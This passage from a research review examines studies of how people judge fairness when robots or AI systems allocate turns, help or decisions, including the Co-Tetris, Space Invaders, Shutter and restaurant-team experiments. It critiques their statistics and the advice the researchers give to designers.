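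Chao and Choi (2026) found nearly the reverse for bad news. In the six experiments of *For me or against me?*, 2,794 participants imagined a dispute at work with a bonus or promotion at stake, and learned that a manager or an AI had decided for or against them. It made no difference who had decided when participants won, but when they lost, they thought the decision was fairer if it came from an AI, because they saw the AI as unemotional. The AI's advantage disappeared once the researchers reminded participants that algorithms often reproduce human biases.

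A promotion dispute surely calls for human judgment, so Lee's distinction between kinds of task can't be the whole explanation. One difference is that the applicant and the call-center worker in Lee's scenarios had not yet won or lost anything. People may doubt in advance that an algorithm can judge them properly, yet find a loss easier to accept when an algorithm decided it. The players who got 10% of the Tetris turns had also lost out. Their fairness ratings lean slightly in the direction Chao and Choi would predict, but the difference is too small to count as support.

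The closest match to the Tetris game is *AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, 2026), a study of 329 German students in 39 university courses who were waiting to hear which presentation or project topic they would get. Lecturers told some courses that an AI had allocated the topics and others that the lecturer had done it, though the process was the same. The study found evidence against an effect of the label on fairness, trust or emotional reactions, which is stronger than failing to detect one. The researchers had expected students to prefer the lecturer. Students' ratings were correlated with whether they liked their topic, but the researchers did not assign good and bad topics at random, so this does not establish that the topic caused the ratings. The allocations were real, and the students would continue to share a classroom afterward. The result agrees with the Co-Tetris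 finding that people mostly judge an allocation by what they get from it.

Even if people rate human and AI allocators as equally fair, they may behave differently afterwards. Chiara Longoni, Ellie Kyung and Luca Cian described a series of experiments in *Unfair decisions by AI could make us indifferent to bad behaviour by humans* (2024), an article that The Next Web republished from The Conversation. People whom an AI had treated unfairly were later less willing to punish a human wrongdoer in an unrelated situation than people whom a human had treated unfairly. The researchers think this may be because people blame an AI less and so feel less driven to act. In a factory, a worker whom a robot has shortchanged might be slower to speak up when a colleague cheats someone else. Co-Tetris gave players no chance to respond to someone else's wrongdoing, so it could have missed a difference between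 human and machine allocators that appears only in how people treat each other later.

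## How fairness judgments change over time, and the advice to designers

In all three Cornell experiments, participants gave their opinions once, after the task had ended. In the 2023 paper, Claure and colleagues argue that this kind of measurement is incomplete, because the fairness of a series of decisions depends on when someone assesses it and on the order of the turns, as well as on the totals. They criticize a "snapshot" view of algorithmic fairness, which assesses single decisions.

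Suppose an allocator gives two Tetris players, A and B, five turns each:

| Order of turns | A–B after 5 turns | After 8 turns | After 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B A B A B A B A B | 3–2 | 4–4 | 5–5 |
| A A A A A B B B B B | 5–0 | 5–3 | 5–5 |

Both games end in an equal split, but halfway through, B has had two turns in one and none in the other, so B's opinion of the allocator presumably depends on when we ask. Claure and colleagues make a bolder claim. They expect the order to matter even after the tenth turn, when the totals are equal. They draw on a model by the organizational psychologists David Jones and Daniel Skarlicki, in which people keep revising their judgments as they learn how a decision-maker works. In the game where B gets none of the first five turns, B might see favoritism, or might work out that the players alternate in blocks of five.

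Co-Tetris did not test either claim, because its program randomized the order and the players rated fairness only after the game. (The strict minimum-share algorithm would never produce the second order, since it reserves turns for each player throughout.)

### Early bias and late bias

Claure studied the question at Yale with the roboticist Marynel Vázquez and others, without Jung. In the first study of their 2026 paper, 40 people played Space Invaders, an arcade game in which players shoot down alien ships. The participant shot at aliens on the left of the screen, while Shutter, a robot arm with a screen for a face, shot at those on the right. A humanoid robot called Nao controlled a third ship and could help either side. Participants earned $1 for each two-minute round in which they beat Shutter.

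In the first round, Nao helped both sides equally, switching after every ten aliens. In one of the next two rounds it favored one player for the first minute and then helped both equally, and in the other it did the reverse. Half of the participants were the favored player, and the other half saw Nao favor Shutter. After each round, participants watched a video of it that stopped three times. At each stop they considered the game up to that point and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that Nao's support "towards me was fair":

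| Nao's help | At 5 seconds | At 60 seconds | At 119 seconds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal throughout | no significant change | | | 3.35 |
| Biased early | 2.88 | 1.92 | 2.22 | 2.34 |
| Biased late | 2.82 | 3.25 | 1.82 | 2.63 |

The equal round always came first, which might partly explain its higher average. But the order can't explain why ratings fell in whichever half Nao favored one person.

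Claure and colleagues describe fairness after early bias in three different ways. They write in the abstract that it is "slower to recover", in the results that it partially recovers, and in the discussion that it "did not recover". The rise from 1.92 to 2.22 was not significant (p = .95, corrected for multiple comparisons). Based on the published standard errors, its margin of error is about half a point, so the data are consistent with anything from no recovery to recovery of most of the 0.96 points lost.

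Participants who gave a low rating at the end may also have been summing up the game accurately rather than holding a grudge. The question covered the whole game so far, and by then Nao had given the favored player about three-quarters of its help. Asking about the last minute alone would have shown whether they noticed that Nao had become fair.

Late bias led to the same three-quarters total as early bias, so the final ratings roughly test whether order matters when totals are equal. They were 2.22 after early bias and 1.82 after late bias, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (Claure, Candon and colleagues, 2024), an earlier preprint that appears to describe the same 40 people, also reports ratings of each round as a whole, which were 1.60 for early bias and 1.63 for late bias. The researchers had predicted that late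 bias would lower ratings more, and suggest that rewatching the game may have kept its last minute from dominating people's memory. The study therefore supports the claim that fairness judgments depend on when people are asked, but not the bolder claim that the order of treatment matters when totals are equal.

Fairness ratings at the video stops did not differ significantly by who benefited (p = .10). Favored participants also gave low ratings for the whole round. The whole-round averages of about 1.6 include both groups, and since the lowest possible rating was 1, the favored half must have averaged below about 2.3. In Co-Tetris, by contrast, favored players rated their share at least as fair as players with half the turns did. Claure and colleagues suggest that people may apply different norms when the one who loses out is a robot. The type of game may also matter, because Co-Tetris partners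 shared a score, whereas Nao's help could decide a contest, and winning with its help may feel like cheating.

### A model of the person watching

The weak recovery after early bias also has a formal explanation. Ahmad and Fukuchi (2026), in *Towards a Cognitive Model for Inferring Dynamic Fairness Perception*, model a person who watches the robot's choices and infers how much weight, α, it gives to helping that person rather than the opponent. A value of 0.5 means equal weight, and 0 means that only the opponent counts. After each choice, the person updates by Bayes' rule, shifting belief toward values of α that would have made that choice likely. The model converts this belief into a fairness score from 0 to 1:

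$$f_t = (1-c_t)\cdot 0.5 + c_t\,g(\mu_t)$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the person's average estimate of α, and $c_t$ is their confidence in it, from 0 to 1. The function g is a bell-shaped curve that equals 1 when $\mu_t$ is 0.5 and 0 at either extreme. Before the robot has done anything, the estimate is 0.5 but confidence is low, so the score is a neutral 0.5. The score rises toward 1 only after a long stretch of balanced help.

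In a simulation of early bias, the score fell sharply and recovered only a little. Once the robot began helping equally, the simulated person stopped believing that α was 0.1 but settled on 0.3, a milder preference for the opponent. That seems sensible, since the robot had given the opponent most of its help.

Ahmad and Fukuchi add that one-sided runs are especially informative. If the robot chose by tossing a coin, ten choices in a row for the opponent would have a 1 in 1,024 chance, while a five–five split, in any order, would occur about a quarter of the time. A person therefore learns more from the run than from the balanced stretch afterwards.

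The model matches the general shape of the Yale results, but Ahmad and Fukuchi knew those results beforehand and ran no human study of their own. They note that the model uses only how often each action occurs, while people may also react to the switch itself or give unfair actions extra weight. If the model also matches new data, a robot could use it before making a planned series of deliveries to estimate how fair they would seem to the slow worker. Claure plans related work in which robots adjust to people's feedback in real time.

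### Harm, choice and wrongdoing

In the 2024 preprint, Claure and colleagues also tried to find out what makes a moment seem unfair. They used Fairness Theory, which the organizational psychologists Robert Folger and Russell Cropanzano developed to explain when people hold someone accountable. Under this theory, an event is unfair when it leaves a person worse off (reduced welfare), whoever caused it could have acted differently (conduct), and it violates a moral standard (moral transgression).

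Each time the video stopped, participants rated how much Nao's strategy had hurt their chances, whether it had feasible alternatives, and how socially appropriate its decisions were. Claure and colleagues then checked which answers predicted an "unfair" rating, using only data from participants who saw Nao favor Shutter. In the table, precision is the proportion of a rule's "unfair" predictions that matched participants' ratings, recall is the proportion of "unfair" ratings that the rule predicted, and F1 combines the two.

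| Rule for predicting unfairness | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced welfare | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Conduct | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Moral transgression | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| All three together | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

The combined rule missed about a third of the unfair moments, which suggests that unfairness doesn't always require all three components. Some of those misses may come from the scoring, which counted a neutral answer as if the component were absent. Conduct was the worst predictor, probably because most participants thought Nao had alternatives all along, in fair moments as well as unfair ones. Only 24% of the answers to that question fell below the middle of the scale.

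The success of moral transgression is less impressive than it looks, because asking whether a decision was socially appropriate comes close to asking whether it was fair. All the rules also did much worse in the equal round, where the best F1 was 0.62. (In the breakdown by round, adding a condition sometimes raises recall, which is impossible. Precision and recall have probably changed places in some rows, which would leave F1 the same.)

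Claure and colleagues wonder whether conduct matters less for robots because people don't see them as making their own choices. Claure, Vázquez and two co-authors examined this in *Did the Robot Really Intend to Harm Me?*, a study of described scenarios presented at the 2025 Human-Robot Interaction conference. As Claure and colleagues summarize it in the 2026 paper, a highly capable robot can provoke stronger fairness judgments than one that follows a fixed program. If that applies to allocation, the cover story in the tower experiment may have made its effect larger, since participants might have minded less had they known that the robot was following a list.

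### What people expected

In the second study in the 2026 paper, 36 pairs of people played side by side. Each player earned $2 by reaching 1,350 points, regardless of how the other did. Shutter now provided the help. The game paused after every minute so that players could rate the robot's actions toward them, which avoids the hindsight of watching a video.

Shutter followed one of four policies. The first switched between players every 15 seconds, and the second helped whoever was at least 50 points behind. The third helped one particular player for 50 seconds of each minute, and the fourth did the same for the other player. Shutter announced its policy before the game and gave a reason each time it switched. Each player had already practiced with Shutter separately. In the shared game, one player had the same policy as in practice, and the other had a new one.

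Players rated the biased policies less fair than the others (2.87 versus 3.71, p = .002). Under a biased policy, the ratings after each minute were 3.05, 3.17 and 2.38. Shutter's policy stayed the same throughout, but before the last rating Shutter announced who had earned the bonus. The late drop may reflect learning the result more than growing tired of the bias. It still supports the argument against measuring fairness at a single moment, since people judged similar treatment differently once they knew the result.

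Claure and colleagues grouped the policies in a way that hides two comparisons that matter for allocation. They counted both equal help and helping the weaker player as unbiased, so the published averages don't show whether people find help according to need as fair as equal help. They also combined favored and unfavored players in the biased games, so the averages don't show whether it mattered who was favored. They had suggested that this made little difference in the first study because the opponent was a robot, and they could have checked that explanation here with human partners. The paper doesn't report this comparison, but the researchers have released the data, so someone else could make it.

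The study mainly tested how expectations affect fairness judgments. Practice shaped expectations more reliably when the robot, Shutter, was even-handed. Of the participants who practiced with either the equal policy or the one that helped the weaker player, 83% expected to see the same policy again. But only 6% of those whom Shutter had favored in practice expected it to favor them again, and 39% of those it had disfavored expected it to disfavor them again.

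Once the result was known, players who had expected an unbiased robot rated a biased one at 2.11 and an unbiased one at 3.85. Among players who had expected bias, the ratings were 2.66 and 3.43, and this gap was not significant (p = .18). Claure and colleagues conclude that for people who expected it, bias "did not meaningfully affect fairness judgments". That conclusion is too strong, because the gap of 0.77 points has a margin of error of about 0.8, so the true gap could be sizable or close to zero. The results section also swaps the definitions of the two variables, describing the shared-game variable as the policy in practice and the expectations variable as the policy in the shared game. This is probably a wording slip, since the rest of the paper uses the variables correctly.

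They recommend that designers build systems that can predict and manage people's expectations. One risk is that a company could improve a biased robot's ratings by telling workers to expect bias, even though the slow worker would still get fewer parts.

### Other things a robot can share

A robot that delivers the same number of parts to each worker can still treat them unequally. It might spend all its spare time helping one of them, or take over the jobs that the other does best. In *Unfair! Perceptions of Fairness in Human-Robot Teams*, Chang, Trafton and colleagues define three kinds of equality for a team of one robot and two people. Equality of workload depends on how many tasks each person completes, equality of capability on how much of the work suited to their strengths each person gets to do, and equality of time on how long the robot works on the same task as each person.

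In one study, 95 people watched a one-minute animation of a restaurant team in which Chris was best at moving boxes, Pat was best at cutting flowers, and a robot called Poli could do everything. Each team member completed six tasks, but in some versions Poli worked only alongside Chris, or took so many boxes that Chris moved only half of them. Viewers then rated how fair Poli had been on each measure, from 1 to 7.

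Viewers could not judge one kind of fairness separately from another. When asked only about capability, they gave a rating of 5.61 when it was balanced and 4.14 when it was not, but the same rating changed almost as much, from 5.55 to 4.11, with how Poli divided its *time*. Chang and colleagues call this a bleed-over effect. This is a problem for the minimum-share algorithm and any other method that guarantees one kind of fairness, because workers who feel neglected in some other way may rate the guaranteed shares as unfair too.

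It is less clear in the restaurant than in Tetris who is better off. Most players want a turn at Tetris, but a box to move may be a chance to use one's strengths or just more work. Chang and colleagues base equality of capability on the idea that people prefer tasks they are good at, which would mean Chris is treated unfairly when Poli takes the boxes. Yet they describe the unfairness as toward Pat, who did more of the tasks Pat was best at. One viewer disagreed, writing that Poli "robbed Chris of his chance to do only what he was good at".

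Chang and colleagues advise designers to keep all such inequalities near zero throughout a task. But they asked for ratings only after the video and compared only complete balance with large imbalances, so they did not test whether brief or small inequalities matter.

### The advice from Cornell

In the 2023 paper, Claure and colleagues offer designers three main suggestions. A machine should track each person's share relative to the others' as a sign of how cohesive the group is. When equal shares are impossible, it should help people feel included in other ways. It should also explain why it gave something to one person rather than another.

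The advice to track shares has the most support from their own data, since Co-Tetris players who got few turns felt more distant from their partners. But the researchers did not build a system that predicts cohesion, and shares alone would probably predict it badly. Their regression explains about 1% of the variation in how close players felt to their partners, compared with 13% of the variation in how fair players thought the distribution was. Shares are therefore a better sign that someone feels unfairly treated than that a team is losing cohesion. The Yale results suggest that a machine should also record when each person got their share and whether the outcome is known yet.

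Claure and colleagues' advice on inclusion relies on other experiments, some co-authored by Jung, in which a robot's remarks or behavior influenced how people took part in a group. Co-Tetris did not test whether kind remarks make up for getting 10% of the turns.

The advice on explanations also comes from other research, which links transparency to trust, perceived fairness and conflict resolution. Co-Tetris gave players no reasons. Two of the other experiments included explanations, and people still reacted badly to unequal treatment. In the tower experiment, the explanation was the cover story, which implied a judgment of people's ability. In the second Yale study, Shutter announced that it would favor one player but never gave a good reason. Neither experiment compared explained allocations with unexplained ones, so workers might still accept a smaller share more readily if they heard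 a true reason that didn't insult them.
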